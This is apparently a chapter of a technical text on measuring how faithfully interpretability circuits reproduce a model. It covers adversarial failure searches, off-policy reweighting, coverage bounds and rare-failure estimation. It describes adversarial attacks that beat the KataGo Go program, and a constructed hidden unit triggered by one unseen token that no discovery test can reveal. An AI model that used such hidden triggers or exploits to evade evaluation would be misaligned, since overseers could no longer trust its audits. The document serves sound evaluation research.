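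In August 2026, the Go champion Ke Jie said that people can still beat the best programs by deliberately playing like an idiot, even after giving the program nine stones (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). His description resembles the cyclic attack, but the article does not mention rings or test particular versions. In September 2026, KataGo's training site reported that training with new transformer models was going well. The earlier transformer lost too, so the change of architecture alone is not a reason to think the weakness has gone.

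### Why failures give no frequency and failed searches prove little

A single confirmed failure refutes a universal claim, such as "the circuit stays within 1 nat of the model on every IOI prompt". How researchers found the failure doesn't matter, as long as the state belongs to A and the measurement is sound. The failure also gives them a specific input to study, as the cyclic positions did.

But the failure is almost no evidence of how often such states occur. KataGo lost 97% of its games to an opponent trained to build rings, while Wu estimated that dangerous rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games. The failure rate depends on who is playing, so neither figure is the true rate. The weakness may never matter to an amateur who uses KataGo to review normal games, but if someone lets strangers play against it for money, the mix of states it faces could change within days of the trick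 becoming public.

A search that finds no failures is weak evidence that none exist, because the search may be poor. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting the weaknesses they found. Several simple attacks they wrote by hand also failed against KataGo with the passing rule.

The nine rounds of retraining provide a clearer example. The opponents from rounds five, six and eight did relatively badly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat. This was not good evidence that those versions were robust, because the final opponent beat them too, even when KataGo searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier opponents had probably become stuck in poor strategies.

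A failed search is more informative if the same method, using the same amount of computation, finds known failures in a comparable system. Researchers can then report how much computation it takes to find a failure. Retraining helped KataGo somewhat by this measure, because new opponents needed more computation to reach a given win rate. Even so, a failed search doesn't show that no failures remain, which would require checking all of A or a mathematical proof.

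Searches also tend to return the same kind of failure. Once an opponent has a trap that wins nearly every game, training does little to push it toward another. *Quality-diversity* search addresses this by collecting strong examples of many kinds instead of only the best one. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which doesn't have to train an opponent to look for situations where a game-playing agent fails. For circuits, one could keep the prompt on which the circuit fails worst for each object, sentence template and name order, so that one extreme case doesn't hide the others.

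### Using the failures to find a better circuit

The obvious next step is to add the failures to the discovery set and search for a new circuit. In the earlier example, a component changes the output by 3 nats, but only on a rare type of prompt. With a threshold of 0.01, ACDC removes it if the 1,000 discovery prompts include none of that type. Adding three such prompts would raise its average effect to 3 × 3/1,003 ≈ 0.009, which is still too low. With four, the average is about 0.012 and ACDC keeps the component. A search that finds a few failures can therefore change the circuit, even if random sampling would need thousands of prompts to find them.

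uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso propose a more direct method, which is to use the maximum or a high percentile of the disagreement as the criterion during discovery. They left this for future work. A criterion based only on the maximum would have an awkward side effect. If the circuit already has a disagreement of 5 on one prompt, removing a component that causes a disagreement of 3 on another prompt leaves the maximum at 5, so the algorithm would see no reason to keep it. Averaging over the worst 1% of prompts would be less vulnerable to this, because the second failure would usually raise the average.

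In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran an ACDC search that gave the model's errors half of the total weight. The resulting circuit reproduced more of the errors but agreed less often with the model's correct answers. The experiment only partly tests the idea, because the extra weight went to the model's errors and not to the states with the highest l(s). It still suggests that a circuit of limited size may fit rare cases better only by fitting common ones worse.

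KataGo was retrained on its failures, whereas here researchers use failures to revise a circuit, but both approaches risk fixing only the known cases. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed opponent was easy, but a newly trained opponent could still win. A revised circuit will probably do well on the failures added to its discovery set, so researchers need to search for new ones, preferably with a different method or starting point.

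## Off-policy evaluation: what old test states say about new ones

A directed search can show that a circuit fails, but not how often it will fail in use. For that, researchers need L(q), the average disagreement between the circuit and the model over the target distribution q. Often they have only measurements on states from d.

Reinforcement learning has a theory for problems of this kind. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a target policy would do using only data from another policy, called the behaviour policy. For example, a hospital may want to predict the results of a new treatment rule from the records of patients treated under the old one.

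### Disagreement in place of reward

To apply the theory to circuits, we can match its terms as follows.

| Off-policy evaluation | Circuit testing |
|---|---|
| Reward in a state | Disagreement l(s) |
| States that the behaviour policy visits | Discovery distribution d |
| States that the target policy visits | Target distribution q |
| Average reward of the target policy | L(q) |

This translation is an argument, not an established method in circuit research. The formulas carry over because they don't depend on what the number attached to each state means, but their assumptions need checking again.

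Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, provides a close precedent using a different kind of explanation, simple surrogate models fitted to a neural network classifier around each of 50 inputs near its decision boundary. Burger measured the squared difference between the surrogate's and the classifier's probabilities, and allowed the distribution of test inputs to differ from the one used for fitting. The average was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.1094 close to the inputs that the surrogates were meant to explain. The overall figure is a weighted average of the errors in each region, so it changes with the weights even if the surrogate stays the same, and off-policy evaluation changes those weights on purpose.

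Researchers can run a model and its circuit on any state they can construct, whereas a hospital can't treat last year's patients again. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) draws a similar contrast between econometricians, who mostly work with records of choices they did not control, and reinforcement learning researchers, who have a simulator and can easily generate millions of trajectories. Circuit researchers are usually in the same position as the reinforcement learning researchers. They can measure l(s) once they have s, but they lack the target states or the probabilities of those states.

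If researchers can sample states from q, they should test the circuit on those states directly, as Rai and colleagues did when they ran each circuit on prompts from the other versions of its task. The average over those states estimates L(q) without any assumption about d. Reweighting old tests is for cases where direct testing is impossible or impractical. For example, a company might know what share of its users' requests falls into each category but be unable to release the requests, the target use might not have started yet, or each measurement might take hours of work by hand.

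### Weighting each old measurement

The method rests on one line of algebra. Multiply and divide by d(s):

L(q) = Σ_s q(s) · l(s) = Σ_s d(s) · [q(s)/d(s)] · l(s).

The right-hand side is an average over d. Writing w(s) for the density ratio q(s)/d(s), we can estimate it from n states s_1 to s_n drawn from d:

L̂(q) = (1/n) Σ_i w(s_i) · l(s_i).

This is importance weighting. A state five times as likely under q as under d counts five times, and a state that q never produces has zero weight. The estimate is right on average as long as d gives some probability to every state where both q(s) and l(s) are above zero.

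Researchers know the ratios exactly if both distributions come from templates, because they chose the probabilities themselves. They also know them if two language models wrote the texts, because each model gives the probability of every token. In other cases, they may have to use the shares of a few broad groups of states instead. They can also train a classifier to tell states from d and q apart and calculate the ratio from its output, but this requires a sample from q, and they could test the circuit on that sample directly.

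If a faithfulness score divides one average over d by another, each average has to be reweighted separately before the division.

The same weights could also change which circuit researchers find. Multiplying each prompt's effect by w(s) turns the average effect that Méloux and colleagues define for an edge into an average over q. ACDC would then keep the rare component it removed in the earlier example, if the states where that component matters are common enough under q. But reweighting can't help if the discovery prompts include none of those states, which may well be the case when the set is small.

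### How many tests the old ones are worth

The variance of the weighted estimate is

Var[L̂(q)] = (1/n) · { E_d[w² l²] − L(q)² }.

Because the weights enter as squares, a few very large ones can dominate. The average squared weight is E_d[w²] = 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-square divergence between q and d, a measure of how far apart they are that equals zero when they are identical. If l(s) can never exceed some maximum M, the variance is at most M²(1 + χ²)/n. Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, prove this bound and connect it to the effective sample size,

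n / (1 + χ²),

which is roughly the number of direct tests on q that would give the same precision.

The KL divergence has no maximum, so this kind of bound requires a different measure of disagreement. The simplest sets l(s) to 1 when the circuit and the model give different answers and to 0 otherwise.

In the taxi model, states deep in a ride and still far from the destination made up 0.1% of states in ordinary rides and 5.4% in the stress test. Suppose researchers have tested a circuit on 10,000 states from ordinary rides and want to know its failure rate in stress rides. Assume the two distributions differ only in how common these deep-and-far states are, so that a deep-and-far state from an ordinary ride is just like one from a stress ride.

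The ratios are 0.054/0.001 = 54 for deep-and-far states and 0.946/0.999 ≈ 0.947 for all others. The average squared weight is

0.001 × 54² + 0.999 × 0.947² ≈ 3.81,

so the 10,000 tests have an effective size of about 2,600. That sounds like plenty. But only about 10 of the 10,000 states are deep-and-far.

Now suppose the circuit fails on 20% of deep-and-far states and nowhere else. Its true failure rate under q is 0.054 × 0.2 = 1.08%. With exactly 10 deep-and-far states in the sample, the chance of seeing no failure is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. (It is 13.5% if we allow the number of such states to vary between samples.) If no failure appears, both the estimate and the standard error calculated from the data are zero. Reweighting works only on failures that the sample contains, a limitation that *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also describes for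 failures of language models.

Even when failures turn up, each one adds 0.54 percentage points to the estimate, which has a standard deviation of 0.76 points around the true 1.08%. Testing just 183 states from stress rides would have been as precise, because they would also include about 10 deep-and-far states. The effective sample size of 2,600 is much higher because it depends only on the weights. It is a good guide to precision when disagreement is unrelated to the weights, but here all the disagreement is in the states with the largest weight.

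Researchers often estimate the effective sample size from the sampled weights, as (Σw)²/Σw². This estimate can be too high. A sample of 1,000 ordinary states has a 37% chance of containing no deep-and-far state. All its weights are then equal, so the formula gives an effective size of 1,000, although the true figure is 262.

Metelli and colleagues also derive a confidence bound from the average squared weight. For the 10,000 tests, the bound puts the failure rate under q at most 8.5 percentage points above the estimate, with 95% confidence, which is too loose to be much use here. Bounding each group separately works better. If none of the 10 deep-and-far tests and none of the other 9,990 failed, the overall rate under q is below about 1.7%, with 95% confidence.

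All of this depends on states within a group being alike, which is doubtful for the taxi model. Ordinary rides seldom get far from their destination, so their few deep-and-far states are probably close to the 20-move boundary. Stress rides can be much further away. The true ratio for the furthest states would then be well above 54. If the circuit also does worse with distance, the weighted estimate would be too low.

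### Steadier estimates

The weights sum to n only on average. If the disagreement is 0.3 on every state, the basic estimate in the taxi example would be 0.29 with 5 deep-and-far states in the sample and 0.32 with 20. The self-normalised estimate divides by the actual sum,

Σ_i w(s_i) · l(s_i) / Σ_i w(s_i),

and gives 0.3 in both cases. It is slightly biased in small samples, but the bias disappears as n grows, and the result can never exceed the largest disagreement in the sample. It also works when researchers know the ratios only up to a constant factor.

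Another option is to average the measurements within each group and then weight the averages by the groups' shares under q. *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (Li, Munos and Szepesvári, 2014) compares this with basic importance weighting in a setting where a policy chooses among K actions. If we replace actions with groups of states, the basic estimate's error comes partly from variation within groups and partly from differences between the groups' averages. Averaging within groups removes the second part, which is 20% of the variance in the taxi example and in other cases can be large enough to make the basic estimate far worse than the best possible one. However, if a group is missing from the sample, we have to guess its average.

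The doubly robust estimate adds a prediction l̂(s) of the disagreement on each state:

Σ_s q(s) · l̂(s) + (1/n) Σ_i w(s_i) · [ l(s_i) − l̂(s_i) ].

We average the predictions over q, then use the old tests to correct them. This estimate is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the ratios or the predictions are right. Jiang and Li (2015) point out in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that good predictions also reduce the variance, because the large weights multiply the prediction errors, which are smaller than the disagreements. We have to fit the predictions on separate data to keep the estimate unbiased.

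How much this helps depends on how well the predictions separate failures from successes within the rare group. Predicting 0.15 for every deep-and-far state and 0 for all others reduces the variance by only 19%. If some internal measurement, such as the strength of the taxi's position signal, made it possible to predict 0.9 for the deep-and-far states where the circuit fails and 0.1 for the rest of that group, the variance would fall to about a twentieth.

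Using predictions does not solve the problem of a sample with no failures. If researchers predict a failure rate of 0.15 for the whole group and all 10 deep-and-far tests show agreement, the correction cancels the prediction exactly and the estimate is again zero.

Averaging l̂ over q also requires either target states or their probabilities. If target states are available, testing on them directly is simpler, unless measuring l(s) takes a lot of compute. If each measurement requires averaging over thousands of corrupted prompts and a prediction takes only one run of the model, it makes sense to predict on many target states and measure on only a few.

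### Weights over whole trajectories

When the states come from an agent's behaviour, d and q may differ because the policies that generated the states differ. For example, the discovery states might come from a model's own play, and the target states from the same model's play after further training.

The probability of a trajectory is a product of action probabilities and environment probabilities. The environment is the same for both policies, so its part cancels, and the ratio for a trajectory of T steps is

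Π_t π_q(a_t | s_t) / π_d(a_t | s_t).

If every action along the way is 1.5 times as likely under the target policy, the ratio is 1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,300 after 20 steps.

Such trajectories are rare under d. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with probabilities of 50% each at every step, and the new one with 75% and 25%. The ratios are then 1.5 and 0.5. Over 20 steps, a trajectory with ten of each action has a weight of 0.06, and only about one in a million has the maximum weight of 3,300. The average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.25 per step, so 10,000 trajectories have an effective sample size of 115 after 20 steps and little more than 1 after 40. Liu, Tang and colleagues call this exponential growth the curse of horizon in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018).

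Weighting each state only by the actions that came before it helps with the early steps. Jiang and Li also apply the doubly robust correction at every step, but they show that the correction reduces only the variance that comes from the choice of actions. The estimate can still vary a lot when the environment is random, even if the predictions are perfect.

Liu and colleagues avoid the product by weighting each state by the ratio of the two policies' state occupancies, d_πq(s)/d_πd(s). Many trajectories can lead to the same chess position, and the disagreement there doesn't depend on which one the players took, so only how often each policy reaches the position matters. Their example is a ring of states where one policy mostly moves clockwise and the other mostly anticlockwise, with the same probability. Trajectory weights grow exponentially, but both policies visit every state equally often,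 so the occupancy ratio is 1 everywhere. If the quantity were a reward that depends on the action, each term would also need the ratio for that action. Disagreement depends only on the state, so on the ring the old measurements need no reweighting.

The occupancy ratio is usually unknown, but it has to satisfy a balance condition. The weight of a state s′ must equal the average of

w(s) · π_q(a|s)/π_d(a|s)

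over all the steps in the old data that led to s′. In a large environment, the data rarely contain two different routes into the same state, so this average is impossible to check state by state. Liu and colleagues instead look for a function w that keeps the two sides equal, on average, after multiplication by any of a large family of test functions. One part of the procedure searches for the test function that exposes the largest imbalance, and the other adjusts w to remove it.

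Marginalized importance sampling requires the probabilities of the logged actions under both policies, and old data that cover the states. The next state must also depend only on the current state and action. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (Xie, Ma and Wang, 2019) gives a version for tasks with a fixed number of steps. It starts from the initial state distribution, which both policies share, and estimates the new policy's state distribution one step at a time, weighting each observed transition by the ratio of the action's probabilities under the new and old policies. The paper's bound on the squared error of the total reward grows with the cube of the number of steps, not exponentially. The bound applies when there are few enough states for the data to contain each of them many times, which is realistic for a small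 maze but not for chess positions.

The method also helps only if different histories lead to the same state. Leela's network, as Jenner and colleagues studied it, receives a single position, so its disagreement with a circuit is the same whichever moves came before. The Sokoban network carries activations from one step to the next, so two visits to the same board can produce different disagreements. For a language model, the state is the whole text so far. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so the occupancy ratio is identical to the product of the token ratios. Xie, Ma and Wang note that, by Jiang and Li's lower bound, no estimator can avoid exponential growth in general when the state is the entire history. To find out how a circuit performs on long texts by a different model, it is therefore better to generate texts with that model and test the circuit on them.

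### Percentiles as well as averages

An average can hide the failures that matter most. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, reweight the whole distribution instead of its mean. They developed the method for the total reward of a trajectory, but we can use the same formula for disagreement on single states. The estimated share of target states with a disagreement of at most x is

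F̂(x) = (1/n) Σ_i w(s_i) · 1[ l(s_i) ≤ x ],

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. From F̂ one can read off the median, the 99th percentile, or the average over the worst 1% of states.

If disagreement in the taxi example is 3 nats on the deep-and-far states where the circuit fails and 0.1 nats on all other states, moving from d to q raises the average only from about 0.10 to 0.13 nats. But the 99th percentile rises from 0.1 to 3 nats, because failures make up 0.02% of states under d and 1.08% under q.

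Estimating that percentile from the old tests is close to guesswork. With self-normalised weights, the estimate from 10,000 ordinary states is 3, the correct value, if at least two of those states are failures, and 0.1 otherwise. The chance of at least two failures is 59%.

Confidence bounds can show this uncertainty. Chandak and colleagues calculate an interval for F at several values of x, then fill in the gaps using the fact that F never decreases. The resulting band contains the whole true curve with, say, 95% probability. The highest 99th percentile of any curve inside the band is then an upper bound on the true 99th percentile, and bounds on the mean and other percentiles from the same band hold at the same time. Unlike the percentile bound uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used, this bound also holds for q, but it needs the ratios and loosens quickly when they are large.

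### Coverage

Each of these estimates requires coverage, meaning that d gives enough probability to every state q can produce. The strongest version puts a limit C on the density ratio. Since disagreement is never negative, it follows immediately that

L(q) ≤ C · L(d).

In the taxi example, C is 54 and L(d) is 0.02%, so L(q) is at most 1.08%. The bound equals the true value because all the disagreement is in the states with the highest ratio. If L(d) had been 2%, the bound would have been 108% and therefore useless.

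Someone who plans to edit or retrain the model doesn't know the target policy yet. The concentrability coefficient covers this case by taking the largest ratio over all the policies under consideration and all time steps. If the coefficient is 10, L(q) is at most ten times L(d) for each of those policies. If the policies include the circuit acting on its own, the bound also applies to the states where its errors compound.

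Researchers can choose test states to keep the ratios small. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) defines coverability as the lowest concentrability that any data distribution could achieve. Coverability can be low even in an enormous state space if a few underlying situations determine what happens, as when a simple game produces millions of screen images. In the taxi example, if researchers can generate deep-and-far states, drawing half of the tests from each group would keep the ratio at or below 2 whatever the shares under q. Mixing in some states from q also limits the ratios. If one test in ten comes from q, no ratio can exceed 10. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses this kind of mixing when it aims its sampling at failures.

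Reweighting can fail even when the old policy gives every state some probability. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap* (Mehrabi and Wager, 2024) uses the example of a queue with no maximum length. In the standard queue model, if the server is busy 50% of the time under the old policy and 75% under the new one, the weight on each length (its new probability divided by its old one) grows by a factor of 1.5 with each additional customer. Every length has some probability under both policies, but the average squared weight is infinite and the effective sample size is zero. If the server were busy 60% of the time under the new policy instead, the effective sample size would be 87.5% of n. Text length could cause the same problem for language models.

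They address this by capping the weights. When the average squared weight is finite, the capped doubly robust estimate is asymptotically as accurate as it would be under a strict limit on the ratio. When that average is infinite, the estimate still converges to the right value, but more slowly. They prove that no method can do better in general over the class of problems they study.

Capping is riskier when the quantity is disagreement. Capping the taxi weights at 20 reduces the standard deviation of the basic estimate from 0.76 to 0.28 percentage points, but it also lowers the average estimate from 1.08% to 0.40%. The typical total error is almost unchanged, and most of it is now bias that makes the circuit look better than it is.

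### Two models that no old test can tell apart

If q can produce states that d never does, more data from d cannot help. For example, we can turn any language model A into a model B by adding one unit that responds only to the embedding of one particular token and changes the model's answer when that token is present. No discovery prompt or corrupted prompt contains the token.

On all of these prompts, A and B have the same outputs and activations, except that B has an added unit whose value is always zero. Ablating that unit by setting it to zero, to its average or to its value on another of these prompts has no effect, because all three values are zero. Any method that searches with these prompts will leave the unit out, so researchers will find the same circuit for both models, with the same L(d). If that circuit matches A on prompts with the extra token, it fails to match B on them. Someone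 who read B's weights might notice the unit, but no experiment that uses only the discovery prompts could reveal it.

Let m be the share of q that d doesn't cover, and let M again be the largest possible disagreement. We can split L(q) into two parts:

L(q) = Σ_covered q(s) · l(s) + Σ_uncovered q(s) · l(s).

Reweighting estimates the covered part of L(q), but the uncovered part can be anything from 0 to mM. For example, if the covered part is 2%, m is 5% and disagreement is either 0 or 1, then L(q) is between 2% and 7%. Even an unlimited number of tests on d would not narrow that range. Guessing the middle of the range limits the error to mM/2.

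No method can guarantee less. The lower bound of Li, Munos and Szepesvári, translated to states, is that for any set of states B and any estimator, there is a pattern of disagreement for which the root-mean-square error is at least

(M/2) · q(B) · √p,

where p is the probability that none of the n tests falls in B. Their proof also compares two cases that are identical outside B. If d never produces a state in B, p is 1 and the bound is mM/2. If B is merely rare, p shrinks as n grows. For the deep-and-far states and 1,000 ordinary tests, p is 0.37 and the bound is 1.6 percentage points, which is more than the true failure rate of 1.08%.

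They also show how large the error can be when there are many more states than tests. Suppose there are a million possible states and 1,000 tests. For any d, some set of 1,000 states has a total probability of at most 0.1%, so the tests miss it entirely at least 37% of the time. If q consists only of states from that set, the error is at least 0.3M.

### Assumptions that can replace coverage

These lower bounds allow any amount of disagreement on an untested state. Researchers can get tighter bounds if they assume some connection between tested and untested states. Jiang and Li warn that every assumption made during evaluation makes the result less credible, so it matters whether there is independent evidence for the assumption.

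One possible assumption is that disagreement is a linear function of a few features of the state, l(s) = θ · φ(s). Researchers can then estimate θ by regression on the old tests and apply it to q. Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, explain that in the one-step case the error depends on

φ_qᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ_q,

where φ_q is the average feature vector under q and Σ is the average of φφᵀ under d. This can be small even if d and q have no states in common. Suppose disagreement rises in a straight line with the number of moves taken, the old tests are spread evenly from 0 to 50 moves, and all the target states are at 80. The density ratio is useless because d never produces such a state, but the expression above is only about 15. Estimating the disagreement at 80 moves takes roughly 15 times as many tests as estimating the average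 over d equally well.

The drawback is that the old tests cannot show whether the line stays straight between 50 and 80. The taxi model shows how such an extrapolation can fail. Beckmann and colleagues found that in ordinary rides its position signal gets weaker with distance to the destination but stronger with the number of moves taken. Adding these two trends would suggest that the moves partly offset the effect of distance in deep-and-far states, but in the stress test the signal dropped sharply there.

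Another approach is to assume a limit on how different the untested behaviour can be. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) examines a method by Rosenfeld and Garg for bounding a classifier's error on new data without knowing the right answers. The method searches a class of models for one that, like model B in the previous example, agrees with the classifier on the old data but disagrees with it as much as possible on the new data. It then assumes that the truth is no worse than this. If the search misses the worst candidate, the bound will be tighter than it should be and may be false. The method also needs inputs from q, and with those it is better to test directly whether a circuit and a model disagree. The method is more useful when the correct answers are missing, rather than the model's outputs.

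Evidence about the mechanism can also replace coverage. If the weights show that no component outside the circuit can affect the answer on a certain kind of input, the tests don't need to include that kind of input. Such evidence would rule out the extra unit in model B, which reweighting cannot do.

For long tasks, a correct assumption about features may still not be enough. The usual method estimates the expected total future reward from each state, working backwards from the last step. Each estimate builds on the one for the next step, so errors can multiply. If every step magnifies the error by 1.5, twenty steps magnify it by the same factor of 3,300 as before. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (2020) proves that good coverage of the features and a truly linear value function are enough for one step, but that over many steps any method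 may still need exponentially many samples.

Bounding the density ratio does not fully solve this either. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) constructed problems with a concentrability of at most 16, where the learner knows that the correct value function is one of two candidates. The number of samples needed to find a good policy still grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states, and they show that the construction extends to evaluating a given policy. The difficulty comes partly from data on states that no policy can reach, which create misleading correlations with the reachable ones. Known methods avoid it by assuming more about the candidate functions, typically that calculating one step backwards from any candidate gives another function in the class. Adding a single function to the class can break this condition.

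These results matter less for L(q) itself, because researchers can measure l(s) immediately on each state. They apply when researchers want to estimate longer-term consequences, such as how much worse an agent would do over a whole task if the circuit chose its actions, and have only a log of past behaviour. That may be the case for an agent that acts on live websites, whereas in chess or a simulated maze researchers can let the circuit play and count the results.

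## Estimating failures on rare, high-stakes states

The estimates so far give equal weight to disagreements of the same size. But people may rely on a circuit in states where a wrong prediction would do far more harm than usual, and such states can be too rare to affect the average.

Let h(s) be the harm that follows if someone relies on the circuit in state s and the circuit is wrong. The harm-weighted disagreement is

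H(q) = Σ_s q(s) · h(s) · l(s).

Suppose an AI agent manages a company's files, and an engineer uses a circuit to predict whether the agent will carry out a command or ask for confirmation first. Let l(s) be 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 otherwise. Nearly all commands are routine, but one in 10,000 would delete the only copy of a file. The engineer can choose between two circuits.

| | Share of states | Harm of a wrong prediction | Circuit A is wrong | Circuit B is wrong |
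|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine commands | 99.99% | 1 | 1% | 3% |
| Irreversible deletions | 0.01% | 100,000 | 50% | 1% |
| Average disagreement | | | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Harm-weighted disagreement | | | 5.01 | 0.13 |

Circuit A's average is three times as good as circuit B's, but its expected harm is almost 40 times as high. Deletions account for 99.8% of that harm, and a test set of 1,000 states drawn from q has a 90% chance of containing no deletions.

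The harm figures are judgements, but they often don't need to be exact. Here, circuit B is the better choice whenever a wrong prediction about a deletion is more than about 400 times as bad as one about a routine command. H(q) measures only the harm from relying on the circuit, not how dangerous the agent is. If the agent deletes the file and the circuit predicted that it would, the disagreement is zero.

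### How many clean tests a small failure rate requires

Suppose a circuit fails on a proportion p of states. The chance that n independent tests show no failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean result, we solve

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. After n tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of one in a million therefore takes about three million tests without a failure. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If one test fails, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n.

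Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that did not occur in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, and readers of circuit studies should ask the same about failures. If the model and the circuit have the same most likely answer, a test that compares only those answers would record no failure, even if the model gave a dangerous action a probability of 40% and the circuit gave it 1%.

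The tests also have to come from the right distribution. In the taxi example, some states are up to 54 times as common under q as under d. If the tests come from d, the bound on the failure rate under q is therefore 54 times as high, and ruling out a rate of one in a million would take 162 million tests.

Even three million tests drawn from q would include only about 300 file deletions, so if none of those failed, the failure rate on deletions would be bounded only at 1%. An engineer who could write 300 realistic deletion commands would get the same bound with one ten-thousandth as many tests.

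### Aiming at failures and correcting for it

When failures are rare but researchers have some idea where to look, they can test mostly in those places and then reweight the results by the density ratio. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) did this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* with two kinds of simulated agent, a car that should not hit a wall and a humanoid that should not fall over. The typical trained humanoid fell once every 110,000 episodes. By the rule of three, ordinary testing would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, more than the researchers had used to train it.

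Their method learns from earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often.

1. During training, record each episode's starting conditions and whether the agent failed.
2. Train a network to predict the probability of failure, f(x), from the starting conditions x and the stage of training.
3. Draw starting conditions from the normal distribution, but keep each one only with probability √f(x). Test the final agent on those.
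4. Divide each observed failure by √f(x), then correct for the share of starting conditions kept.

The square root gives the lowest variance because luck also affects whether the agent fails. If step 3 used f(x) itself, too few tests would go to starting conditions where failure is unlikely but possible, and each failure there would have a very large weight.

| | Ordinary testing | Aimed testing |
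|---|---|---|
| Car: episodes to find one failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid: episodes to find one failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Car: episodes to estimate the failure rate | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid: episodes to estimate the failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

(The first two rows are medians over five agents. In the last two, the estimate has to fall within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.)

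Finding a failure took much less testing than estimating the failure rate, which requires sampling from every kind of failure. Multiplying the prediction f(x) by a constant leaves the estimate unchanged, so f(x) doesn't have to be accurate in absolute terms. But the final agent has to fail in roughly the same situations as its predecessors. A simpler method, which re-ran the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, found no failures for one of the humanoids, although that agent fell from other positions.

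An estimate that misses one kind of failure can look precise and still be wrong. Suppose the true failure rate is two in a million, split equally between two kinds of failure, and the aimed sampling makes the first kind 10,000 times more common and the second kind 100 times rarer. In 10,000 tests, researchers will see about 100 failures of the first kind and almost certainly none of the second. They will estimate a rate of one in a million, half the true rate, with a standard error of about 10% of the estimate. If they repeat the whole set of tests many times, about one set in 10,000 will include a failure of the second kind, which carries a weight of 100 and raises that set's estimate to about 1%. The estimates average out to the true rate, but nearly all of them are too low by about half. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

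Uesato and colleagues could rule it out because they had the results of 5 million ordinary episodes for the car and 20 million for the humanoid. Without such a check, a small standard error gives little reassurance. This also applies to *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, which gradually shifts its sampling towards inputs where a language model fails and reports relative standard errors of about 1% for models that are wrong on 0.01% to 0.1% of inputs.

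### Outputs that occur once in a billion prompts

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods on much rarer events. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight distributions of random prompts, such as English words in random order. For each pairing of model and distribution, they chose 256 tokens, each of which the model ranked first on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion prompts. They measured these probabilities by running the models on 4.3 billion prompts. Each method could use only 65,536 model calls, so ordinary sampling would almost always have returned an estimate of zero.

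Two of the methods used importance sampling. One changed the probability of each input token according to its average effect on the target token's score, treating every position separately. The other moved from prompt to prompt by replacing one token at a time, and could find combinations of tokens that had an effect only together.

Two further methods extrapolated from activations, without searching for a prompt that produced the target. The better one, quadratic logit decomposition, records the model's final activations on n prompts and splits each into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then combines every first part with every second part to get n² artificial activations, and counts how many would rank the target token first. This is accurate if the two parts are independent, but they can be uncorrelated without being independent.

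Both importance-sampling methods did better than quadratic logit decomposition, which did better than ordinary sampling. Of the two, the one that treats positions separately worked best in the smaller models, and the one that searches for combinations worked best in the larger ones. Wu and Hilton still see a reason to pursue extrapolation. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that produces a given output, but we could easily estimate the output's probability by treating the hash as random.

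Their ranking depended partly on the scoring. Their loss is infinite when an estimate is zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) ran the same benchmark with a loss that stays finite at zero, so it needs no such adjustment. The importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, a new method did best on two of the three models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the third. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition beat the new method because it tends to overestimate. Someone checking for catastrophic failures might prefer that bias.

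The new method is a form of splitting, which breaks one very small probability into several larger ones. For a score l and rising thresholds b_1 to b_m,

Pr(l ≥ b_m) = Pr(l ≥ b_1) · Pr(l ≥ b_2 | l ≥ b_1) · … · Pr(l ≥ b_m | l ≥ b_{m−1}).

Researchers start with an ordinary sample, keep the highest-scoring tenth, and set a threshold at the lowest score kept. They make new cases by applying small random changes to the ones they kept, rejecting any that fall below the threshold. Then they raise the threshold and repeat. Six rounds that each keep a tenth reach a probability of one in a million. With 1,000 cases per round, that takes about 6,000 tests instead of three million, but the cases are related, so the estimate is less precise than one from 6,000 independent tests. Parulekar and Liu applied the changes to activations, and some of their worst underestimates occurred because the distribution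 they assumed for activations fit the real one poorly.

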